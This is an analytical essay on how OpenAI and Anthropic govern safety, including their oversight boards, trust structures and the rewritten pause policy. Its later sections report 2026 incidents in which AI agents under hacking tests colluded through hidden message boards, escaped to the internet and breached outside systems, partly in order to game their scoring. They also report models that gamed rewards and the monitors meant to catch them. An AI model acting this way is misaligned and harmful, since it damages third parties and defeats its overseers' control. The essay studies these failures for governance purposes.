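OpenAI's rules for everyday releases are in its Preparedness Framework, its main frontier safety policy. As in 2024, the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. As Stokel-Walker describes, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, although the Foundation's committee can intervene. The framework did not mention the committee's power to halt a release because OpenAI had last updated it in April 2025, before the restructuring.

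The memorandum also refers to an "effective approval right" for the committee over the company's actions on safety and security. How much power this gives the committee depends heavily on the exact wording of the contract that defines the right, which OpenAI has not published. If no model can be released without the committee's consent, members who lack information can withhold consent until they have it. But if the chief executive's decision stands unless they object, they have to build a case against a launch that other people have already scheduled, as Thiokol's engineers had to do the night before Challenger launched.

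Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model. He said that its questions had held up other releases too, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain found this encouraging in its September 2026 review, but noted that OpenAI had not disclosed when or why the delays happened. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether the company gave up anything important. The coalition also found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had their own staff to investigate what the company told them.

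For most of the first year, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The two directors who joined that year, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards and ran companies that were OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for a second director, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the safety committee. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website critical of the company, his appointment meant that two of the 11 directors served only the nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) said he did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control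 of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the public to judge AI companies by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and did not offer his own strong reputation for caution as a reason to trust OpenAI.

Two months later California sued the company over a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) quotes Bonta blaming "an internal culture" that put growth and speed before safety. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court. Still, Bonta, who had negotiated the committee's powers a year earlier, now thought that the company's culture had not changed enough. His suit also suggests that the state's interest in OpenAI's jobs and taxes did not deter him from acting against it.

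### Too little power or too little accountability

Many of OpenAI's critics think its nonprofit board was too weak. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) considered a controlling nonprofit more promising than a public benefit corporation alone, because it changes who holds power instead of only telling directors what to consider. But they expected ordinary companies to raise more money and lure away engineers, which would push OpenAI to become more like them. They also worried that an impressive structure would make regulators complacent.

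*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares three legal forms. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation. OpenAI went from nonprofit to hybrid to public benefit corporation, and Anthropic combines a public benefit corporation with a trust. Lévesque concludes that all three companies resolve conflicts in favour of financial interest. If so, their legal form has mattered less than its designers hoped. But the comparison is weak evidence that form can never matter, because all three need enormous sums from investors and compete with one another, which could hide any effect of a better form. The delays Kolter described may also be exceptions to Lévesque's conclusion, depending on how much money they cost.

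Fried and Reiter worry about the opposite danger. They call people "guardians" if they choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission, and argue that guardians can do too much as well as too little. Their main example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to a board whose independent directors would protect the brand's social mission, and the arrangement worked quietly for about two decades. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the firm that sold the ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever investments, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute. In 2022, Unilever gave the Israeli firm what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently.

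The directors had therefore hurt investors and achieved the opposite of their own goal, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". Fried and Reiter think the same thing happened at OpenAI, where the board nearly destroyed the company, Altman came back, and the researchers most concerned about safety later left to start competitors. In their view, investors cannot replace guardians who go wrong, and nobody can design a bonus that rewards guardians for benefiting humanity.

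Their evidence is thin, as they partly admit. They know of only three companies with such guardians, and Fortune (2026) made this sample sound like a track record by reporting that one had failed, one had melted down and the third was about to go public. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. OpenAI's investors were alarmed by the crisis but did well afterwards. Less than a year later, new investors were offering to value the company at about $150 billion, compared with $86 billion before the crisis. It is also unclear whether the board caused the departures. Sutskever stayed for another six months and Murati for another ten, and Leike, who left with Sutskever, blamed the company's priorities.

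The dismissal also backfired because the directors could not enforce it, so this evidence that guardians do too much is partly evidence that they had too little power. They could remove the chief executive, but they lacked reliable information, their own staff and an established way to delay a single product. A board in that position can either tolerate a problem or start a crisis. The powers the safety committee has had since 2025 are better suited to ordinary disagreements, and it seems to have used them without putting the company at risk.

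Fried and Reiter are right that guardians should answer to someone, but it need not be investors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest letting the government appoint one or a few directors, which would give it information and a voice without control. OpenAI's guardians already answer in part to two attorneys general, who can intervene if the guardians neglect the mission. At Anthropic, the trustees who choose most of the directors answer to shareholders, who can remove them with a large enough majority. Fried and Reiter expect this to make a crisis like OpenAI's less likely, but also to make the trustees more willing to give in when investors object to the cost of safety.

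## Anthropic, 2021 to 2026: a company that relies on committed founders and a trust

Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei and six colleagues left OpenAI because of disagreements about AI safety. They wanted different safeguards for their own company, Anthropic, which they founded in 2021 as a for-profit without a nonprofit above it. It is now a public benefit corporation. In 2023 they added a trust that chooses directors, and a policy in which they promised not to build models they could not make safe.

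The founders' plan depended on selling products. Anthropic argues that effective safety research requires the most advanced models, that the company needs commercial success to pay for them, and that a successful company can draw its rivals into a "race to the top". By this reasoning, the goals of safety and sales usually align. But it also gives the company a lasting reason to keep up with its competitors, however dangerous the race becomes.

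The founders appear to have made a real sacrifice before either safeguard existed. By the company's account, it had trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, by the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known company in the field, while Claude reached the public only in March 2023. No trustee or regulator had asked for the delay. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the motive, and Claude may not have been ready to sell, but the delay probably lost the company an early lead with consumers.

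### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the trust in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. The company reasoned that its legal form was too weak by itself, because only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors. It therefore created a special share, Class T, which carries no right to profits but can elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic gave this share to a trust with places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company. Under the original plan, the number of directors the trust could elect would grow in stages to a majority of the board within four years.

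The trustees also receive advance notice of some major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a forum post based on the company's certificate of incorporation, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares.

The trustees do not manage the company. A spokesperson told TheWrap in December 2023, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that they could not dismiss the chief executive or any other employee. To remove Amodei, they would need directors willing to do it. Anthropic says the trustees should focus mainly on long-range issues and extreme events, and does not expect them to intervene in ordinary commercial decisions. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with the company while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the founders wanted stability, but she thought something like the OpenAI crisis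 could still happen at Anthropic.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search for people with, among other qualities, "strong character". Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Their terms are as short as those of OpenAI's safety advisers in 2024, but Anthropic's chief executive does not formally decide who stays. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is still "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

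The two original trustees who knew most about AI and national security soon left. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, resigned in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest. Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, left in April 2024 for a government post. By October 2026 the chairman was Neil Buddy Shah, who works in global health. The other trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined that month.

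None of these four made a career in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees have not made up for this by appointing specialists as directors. Their choices include the co-founder of Netflix and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Bernanke has led the institution that Caputo wanted AI companies to imitate, so he knows how independent officials protect themselves. But he would need help to check a claim by Anthropic's staff that a new model was safe.

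The rules for changing the trust are the hardest part to assess. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes, but it also included "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company said that it might not get an experimental structure right the first time. It also said that the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but not how large it had to be. In early October 2026, loops found no such provision in the certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

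The secrecy matters even if nobody uses the override. Trustees who know that shareholders could take away their powers have a reason to avoid decisions that shareholders would hate. Outsiders cannot judge how strong that reason is without knowing who would have to vote and by what margin. Loops also pointed to an unpublished voting agreement that may oblige the trust to appoint certain directors.

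### Trusting the executives or the trust

In 2025 an Anthropic employee and an outside critic argued on an online forum about how much power the trust really had. The employee had written down in advance what would make them resign, including abolition of the trust without a good replacement, a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy, and a loss of confidence in the leaders' integrity. The employee had also resolved not to count pay, or shares pledged to charity, as a reason to stay.

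The employee trusted Anthropic's current leaders but still wanted a "legally and practically binding mechanism", because the financial stakes would rise and other people would eventually take over. The employee thought the trust provided one. It had the legal right to appoint a majority of directors, the company consulted it on changes to the safety policy, and it received reports on a model's dangers and safeguards before release.

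The critic accepted that the trust had these legal powers but doubted that it used them independently. From outside, executives seemed to have a great deal of influence over whom the trustees appointed, and the trustees seemed to work part-time and have no experts of their own. The critic still rated Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build AGI, while adding that this was not a high bar. The critic based this rating on a good opinion of Amodei and other executives, formed partly from private knowledge, and not on the trust.

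The employee was therefore asking for structure, while the outside critic relied mainly on the executives' character. The critic's private knowledge of them may be accurate, but people who don't know them cannot check it. The employee's resolution to resign shows real commitment, but Jan Leike and others had already resigned from OpenAI without changing its priorities much.

The critic also suggested ways to strengthen the trust. It could employ a safety researcher who held no shares in Anthropic, reported directly to the trustees and could not be dismissed by the company. At least one trustee could work full-time. Amodei could tell his staff that he would not manoeuvre against the board if it tried to remove him, and that they should not undermine it either. This last proposal requires no spending and addresses the kind of resistance that defeated OpenAI's directors in 2023, though staff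 could forget such a promise in a crisis.

The employee found much of this criticism uninformed, arguing that outsiders often misread how boards normally work and that a few months' delay in filling a seat may only mean the trustees are looking for the right person. This is a reasonable defence of a short vacancy, but according to a lawyer's 2024 account, the trust was due to control three of the board's five seats that November. Anthropic did not announce that the trust's appointees formed a majority until April 2026.

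The trust's appointees soon lost their majority. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The certificate then in force let the chief executive break a tie if he had no conflict of interest. For more than four months, Amodei and the other two shareholder-chosen directors could therefore have outvoted the trust's appointees on most questions.

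### The charge of broken assurances

In November 2025 another critic accused Anthropic, in a long post on the same forum, of repeatedly going back on its word. One accusation concerned the company's early years, when some people left conversations with its leaders believing that Anthropic would not build models more advanced than its competitors', though it later did. Anthropic seems never to have published such a promise, so the dispute is partly about what those people were entitled to conclude.

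A commenter who said that about two-thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares agreed that Anthropic had done "various shady things" but thought the post was unfair. He wanted the critic to name a standard, show that Anthropic had broken it, and compare Anthropic with other companies. A leader who acts against an earlier statement may have been dishonest or may have changed their mind for good reasons, and the post did little to distinguish the two. The critic replied that "untrustworthy" can still be an accurate summary of a whole company. A third reader thought motives were irrelevant because people needed to know whether Anthropic would keep future commitments when it had an incentive to break them.

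That reader's question is more useful to outsiders, and it is a reason to look at what Anthropic had promised in writing rather than at remarks in private conversations.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other large AI company had a frontier safety policy. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, named after the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level required certain protections against theft and misuse. Under the policy, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models advanced faster than its protections.

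Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met these conditions, though the people judging had designed the policy and presumably wanted it to succeed. Under the October 2024 version, the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer", Jared Kaplan, both founders, decided whether the safeguards were good enough and then informed the board and the trust.

The policy did affect the release of Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones, so it released the model with the stricter protections of the third level. However, it met that level's security standard partly by narrowing it shortly before the release, so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders who might steal the model.

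The exceptions to the promise had also grown. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In a note in the 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones and so put the world at serious risk.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the general promise to pause. It would now delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a "significant lead" over its competitors. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it thought the whole industry should do. The company also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap setting out its goals, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models.

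Anthropic's main reason was that rivals would not pause. It argued that if a careful company stopped while others went on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that had stopped could no longer study the most advanced models. The company also said that evaluators often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company was likely to achieve the security required at the highest levels without government help.

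The first reason is weaker than it looks because Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. A promise to pause is only worth making if the company might later want to continue, and competition was the most likely reason it would. But Anthropic had also hoped other companies and governments would adopt similar rules. Several companies published safety policies, but no government required them all to pause under the same conditions.

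The argument about impossible requirements is better. Staff who must either certify a safeguard or stop the company have a strong reason to find the safeguard adequate. If they cannot meet the standard honestly, they may interpret it generously. A safety policy can then become a formality, as the surgical checklist seems to have done in many Ontario hospitals. It may be safer for a company to admit that its protections fall short and publish the remaining risk, but only if somebody outside the company can act on what it publishes.

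After the rewrite, a commenter in the earlier forum exchange asked the Anthropic employee why the change did not count as a wilful violation of the policy. Anthropic had followed its own procedure for amendments, but the commenter thought this hardly mattered if the company would predictably change the policy when it became too burdensome, and asked what the policy then added beyond trust in the leaders. This is the main objection to the rewrite. Anthropic gave reasons why keeping its promise might have been unwise, but they do not answer the objection, because outsiders had relied on the promise to hold even if the company's leaders came to think it unwise.

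The policy rewrite is the clearest test so far of Anthropic's founders and its trust. The founders who made the promise still ran the company when it dropped the promise, so a change of leadership cannot explain the decision. They may have been as worried about AI as ever and sincerely believed that a pause would make things worse. Their general commitment to safety did not bind them to this particular safeguard. The rewrite is weaker evidence about structural reform, because management had always controlled the policy. Its wording was strict, but the company it restricted could rewrite it with the approval of its own board.

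The trust was the only body in this process that might have refused. Anthropic had to consult it, and by then the trustees had chosen about half of the directors who voted on policy changes. The trustees did not object publicly, and there is no publicly known case of the trust overruling Anthropic's management on any question. They may have agreed with the founders, persuaded them to change a draft, or decided that they would lose a fight. Although fewer people trust OpenAI's leaders, there is better public evidence of a working check at OpenAI, where the safety committee requested two delays.

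### Founders, trustees and shareholders after the offering

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, at an expected value of about $1.5 trillion. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes five classes of shares that separate the right to profits from the right to vote.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters | Yes |
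| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Almost none | Yes |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders' votes decide who gets the other three seats. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so Amodei needs the support of at least three of the others. This is only a modest check on him, since the seven founders chose one another and two of them are siblings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge reduces what they personally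 gain from a risky release, though their charities would still gain from a higher share price.

These arrangements protect Anthropic well against its investors. All other holders of general votes together have 49.9%, so they cannot replace any director if the founders and trustees oppose the change. The prospectus also warns buyers that the company may make decisions that hurt its financial results. An investor who buys after reading this will find it harder to complain later that Anthropic put safety first.

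The trust has less protection against the founders. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each has pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most say. Anthropic presumably wanted to give this power to people who care about more than money, but many of them also joined because they admired the founders.

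If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's founders and staff could reverse a chief executive's dismissal by voting, whereas OpenAI's staff did so in 2023 by threatening to leave. If the trustees appointed directors who dismissed Amodei over safety, the other founders could overrule the trust, provided enough employees also sided with him. This would be more orderly than what happened at OpenAI, and it would protect the company from a foolish board. It also means that trustees can probably restrain Anthropic's leaders only in a dispute that divides the founders or turns the staff against them.

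It is also unclear who can stop a release. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes a board safety and risk committee made up of Vas Narasimhan of Novartis and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. But Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring a decision on a dangerous model to go to the board. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, has a written right to halt a release.

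Because the trust controls most of the board seats, Nasdaq counts Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the ordinary safeguard of an independent committee for nominating directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on its nominating committee. That committee normally proposes candidates for the board, though the trustees still elect their own four directors.

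Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the offering to put more pressure on this structure. Anthropic's contracts already create some pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company's cloud computing agreements total around $450 billion over seven to ten years and that it cannot cancel most of them. Spread evenly, that is $45 billion to $64 billion a year, compared with revenue of $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. But revenue was growing fast, reaching $16.8 billion in the last three of those months, and the company had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

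Anthropic could therefore pay for a pause of several months. Losing customers and researchers to its rivals would hurt it more, and the founders cited this risk when they dropped the old promise. According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus confirms that the company will not slow down alone. In it, Anthropic also tells investors that it expects to fall behind unless it can use its models to build better ones.

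The founders' extra votes will end once most of them have left. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so nobody can replace the whole board at once, and the trust will have more power than anyone else. Anthropic relies on its founders' character while they stay, and will rely on its structure after they leave. The Navy's reactor programme made a similar transition when Rickover left, but presidents could have removed him at any time.

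## The agent incidents of 2026: what failed inside the companies and who ordered the pauses

In July 2026, four months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Agents are AI models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Both companies were measuring how well the agents could hack, which helps them decide what protections a model needs before release. Neither company had intended the agents to attack real targets.

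### The breach of Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents working on a set of hacking problems broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It had left out some of the protections it uses in its commercial products so that it could see the agents' full ability. But the agents found an unplanned way to leave messages for one another, and then a way onto the internet.

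METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release.

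Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, and said so publicly a day later.

METR's review contains a lot about the agents but little about the company. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report. The review did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or remedies. Almost everything known about the organisational causes therefore comes from OpenAI.

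### The warnings OpenAI missed

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They show that staff had several chances to intervene before the breach:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation and found that agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
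- On 4 July heavy activity by the agents made the same service crash. The next day responders discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses they knew about.
- On 7 July OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations. By the next day agents were on the internet again and had built a new message board.

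Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI had software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on the evaluations in question. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident. The failure to act is more troubling, because an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had treated it as a reason to stop. Two weeks before the breach, people at OpenAI had received an alert, understood roughly what the agents were doing, and let them continue.

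The people in charge also lacked information that others had. The responders of 27 June knew about the message board, but OpenAI's technical report says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response were aware of neither its existence nor its significance. They dealt with a faulty software service and did not ask why agents that were supposed to work alone had been cooperating. The late-May observation might have mattered even more, because OpenAI trained the experimental model while the first message board was in use. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication had become more serious during one of the training runs behind the model.

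OpenAI's remedies suggest which duties nobody had clearly held. The company already had a response plan for AI safety incidents. It now promises to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can halt a run, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. It says the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident. A security team could reasonably think strange model behaviour was a matter for researchers, while researchers could leave a break-in to security. Bert Dunn's memo before Three Mile Island stalled between departments in much the same way.

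The test also made trouble more likely. It contained 898 problems, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Those 198, about 22%, accounted for 93% of the problems the agents discussed on the message board. Some of these problems probably had no solution, yet the agents kept trying, and some agents took greater risks as they went on. Other agents declined to join the attack and wrote that it was unethical. No software was reading the agents' reasoning, so nobody at OpenAI was alerted by these refusals.

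Some causes are still unclear. OpenAI says its technical report focuses on technical lessons and that the company is still reviewing how staff handled the early signs. It has not explained why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue, or whether they felt pressure to finish the evaluation. The breach came from later runs, so stopping the June run would not necessarily have prevented it, but properly investigating that run might have.

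### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, dates the earliest of these to April. In the most serious case, a model obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model released harmful software that ran on 15 real machines.

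The tests took place in an environment run by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access. They did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company knew. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they happened, but it generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. The breaches therefore went unnoticed for up to three months. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed them either.

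At first Anthropic described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave more weight to the models' behaviour. It identified a tendency to explain away evidence that the targets were real and a willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier publications about its models, so it knew of these tendencies before the breaches became public.

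In the August post, Anthropic also acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. That spring it had run a company-wide security drive, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and pausing most new product features. But it had overlooked evaluations in that drive, especially those that other companies ran.

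Anthropic's training had a separate weakness. The company trains models on practice tasks that reward success, and by spring its staff were producing these tasks faster than they could check them. Some tasks were impossible or rewarded cheating, and the company believes that training on such tasks encourages models to misbehave elsewhere. Automated monitors flagged many of the faulty tasks, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms.

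### What the companies stopped, and who decided

Both companies halted work after discovering the breaches. Anthropic had also done so twice earlier in the year.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it stopped | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | It discarded three days of training on a new model | Staff saw the model gaming its rewards |
| April | Anthropic | It froze changes to its training tasks for about a month | Staff could not check new tasks fast enough |
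| 20 to 25 July | OpenAI | The hacking evaluation, then all training and use of the experimental model | Evidence that its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| From 23 July | Anthropic | All hacking evaluations | OpenAI's disclosure and the first suspicious records |
| By late August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training of unreleased models, for several weeks | The July disclosures |
| By late August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of that kind | The need for stronger security after the breach |

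In their accounts, neither company identifies the executive or committee that ordered these stops or cites a rule that required them. Anthropic's August post does not invoke its safety policy or mention the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI says its remedies went through its established safety governance, which it says includes the Safety Advisory Group and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, but it does not say that either body ordered a pause.

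The Foundation's committee may have acted privately. But its clearest power is to halt a release, and the model behind most of the attack was never meant for release. The danger arose during training and testing, when fewer people outside management are watching. Neither company mentioned regulators in its account of the pauses, and California sued OpenAI in November, about four months after the breach.

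### Do committed leaders stop in time?

Defenders of ethical commitment can point out that nobody seems to have forced these companies to stop. OpenAI says its pause added significant cost and delay to its research. OpenAI lost no product by abandoning the experimental model, but it also interrupted the training of models it meant to sell. Anthropic's decisions in February and April are better evidence, because they came before any public scandal. Leaders who cared only about speed would have had little reason to publish so many of their own mistakes.

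The timing supports a less flattering interpretation. OpenAI's staff let a run continue on 27 June and restarted evaluations on 7 July, when they already knew that agents had taken over an internal service. The large pauses came after an outside company was harmed. Anthropic's breaches began in April, but it looked for them only after a competitor published its own failure. Publicity prompted that search when Anthropic's concern for safety had not. Similarly, one airline's warning might have saved another's passengers in 1974.

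Anthropic's earlier pauses do not fully settle this question. Discarding three days of training may have served sales as well as safety, because a model that games its rewards is also a worse product. The month-long freeze in April, during which Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of its training tasks, was probably more expensive. But the company has not said what the freeze cost or whether it delayed a release, so outsiders cannot tell how much it gave up.

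Both companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume. On 26 August OpenAI said its largest planned run was still on hold. In September it told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its most capable public model, two days after that statement (Fortune, 2026). This was probably the run it had been holding back. OpenAI may have met every condition it had set, but no outsider had to agree. Fortune notes that both companies were preparing to go public at the time, which gave them reason both to appear careful and to keep up with each other.

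The record of that summer is therefore consistent with leaders who will stop when they see serious harm, but who choose when and on what conditions. Their willingness to stop offers some protection, since a more reckless company might have carried on, but it offers less against an accident in which the first serious harm cannot be undone.

Anthropic distinguishes between a company slowing down on its own and an industry slowing down together. It says an industry-wide slowdown requires governments and companies to coordinate in a way that others can verify, and that it wants a mechanism for this as soon as possible. This position is consistent with its reason for dropping the promise to pause, but by taking it Anthropic also concedes that its own restraint has limits that only outsiders could remove.

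### Were the companies drifting?

In their September 2026 paper, Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are prone to the normalisation of deviance that Diane Vaughan found at NASA. They identify four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. The incident reports support some of these mechanisms better than others.

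Structural secrecy best explains both incidents, which could have happened without anyone hiding anything. Information about the message board existed inside OpenAI for weeks without reaching the leaders who needed it. In Anthropic's case, two companies each misunderstood what the other had set up.

Production pressure is a plausible cause but harder to show. Anthropic admits that it was creating training tasks faster than it could vet them, as one would expect of a company in a hurry. OpenAI restarted its evaluations within three days of the crash. But no published document on these incidents links a particular bad decision to a deadline, whereas the records of the 737 MAX and the space shuttle do.

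The evidence for false assurance is mixed. OpenAI had tested its closed environment and trusted it, and the agents' misconduct in May and June had caused no known serious harm outside the company. Staff who let the June run continue may have begun to see such behaviour as normal, but they may equally have failed to understand it, since they had known about it only briefly. In July, OpenAI's leaders did not know enough about the message board to make a decision like that of the shuttle's engineers, who had knowingly accepted damaged O-rings.

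There was little independent oversight to erode, because no regulator had ever supervised these evaluations as closely as the FAA once supervised Boeing. Barkett and colleagues themselves call the governance of AI "embryonic". The remedy may therefore be to help a new regulator acquire expertise and access, rather than to restore the independence of a lapsed one.

The paper's historical cases also limit what it can prove. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. Because all three ended in failure, the selection leaves out organisations that ran safely under the same conditions, a weakness Perrow saw in accident research. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end in failure, and that consistency with the theory "is not proof". The departure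 of safety researchers, for example, could be a sign of drift or of an organisation adapting under difficult conditions.

It does suggest a way to tell learning from drift. A company that is learning should change its safety rules in response to new information about danger, while one that is drifting should change them in response to its competitors and make the wording more permissive. By this test, the changes both companies made after July look like learning. Anthropic's February policy rewrite is harder to classify. Its main reason, that rivals would not pause, points to drift, but its argument about unworkable requirements points to learning. A few revisions are too little evidence to settle the matter, and the same company could well be learning about security while drifting on its larger commitments.

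Barkett and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI companies think about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did. They reply that awareness is not enough if the structure stays the same, though they admit this is easier to assert than to verify. Anthropic's breaches give their argument some support, because its researchers had already described the tendencies its models later showed on the internet, but nobody had made sure the test environment would contain a model that acted on them.

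### Culture and the rules that might change it

In an October 2026 essay, David Robinson called for a change of culture deeper than rules or laws. The events at OpenAI show why this is attractive. Responders had an alert and an explanation for it on 27 June, and nothing in the company's account suggests that a rule forbade them to stop the run. People with a stronger habit of stopping when surprised might have stopped it. Barkett and colleagues also doubt that more rules would be enough, because people who normalise a danger are usually following the rules they have.

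But a rule could also have helped the on-call staff. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders now have to justify continuing, whereas in June somebody had to justify stopping. A junior employee needs less courage under the new rule, because they can point to the procedure instead of personally insisting that an expensive run should end. Airlines changed first officers' habits in a similar way.

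The rule has weak points. Someone at OpenAI decides which alerts count as severe, and the responders work for the company whose run they are pausing. If most alerts prove false, staff may learn to dismiss them quickly, as Anthropic's reviewers dismissed correct flags. Anthropic has automated more of the response in its evaluations. When its new monitoring software detects an attempt to escape, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The software doesn't have to wait for an employee on call who might hesitate, but it can only stop behaviour it recognises.

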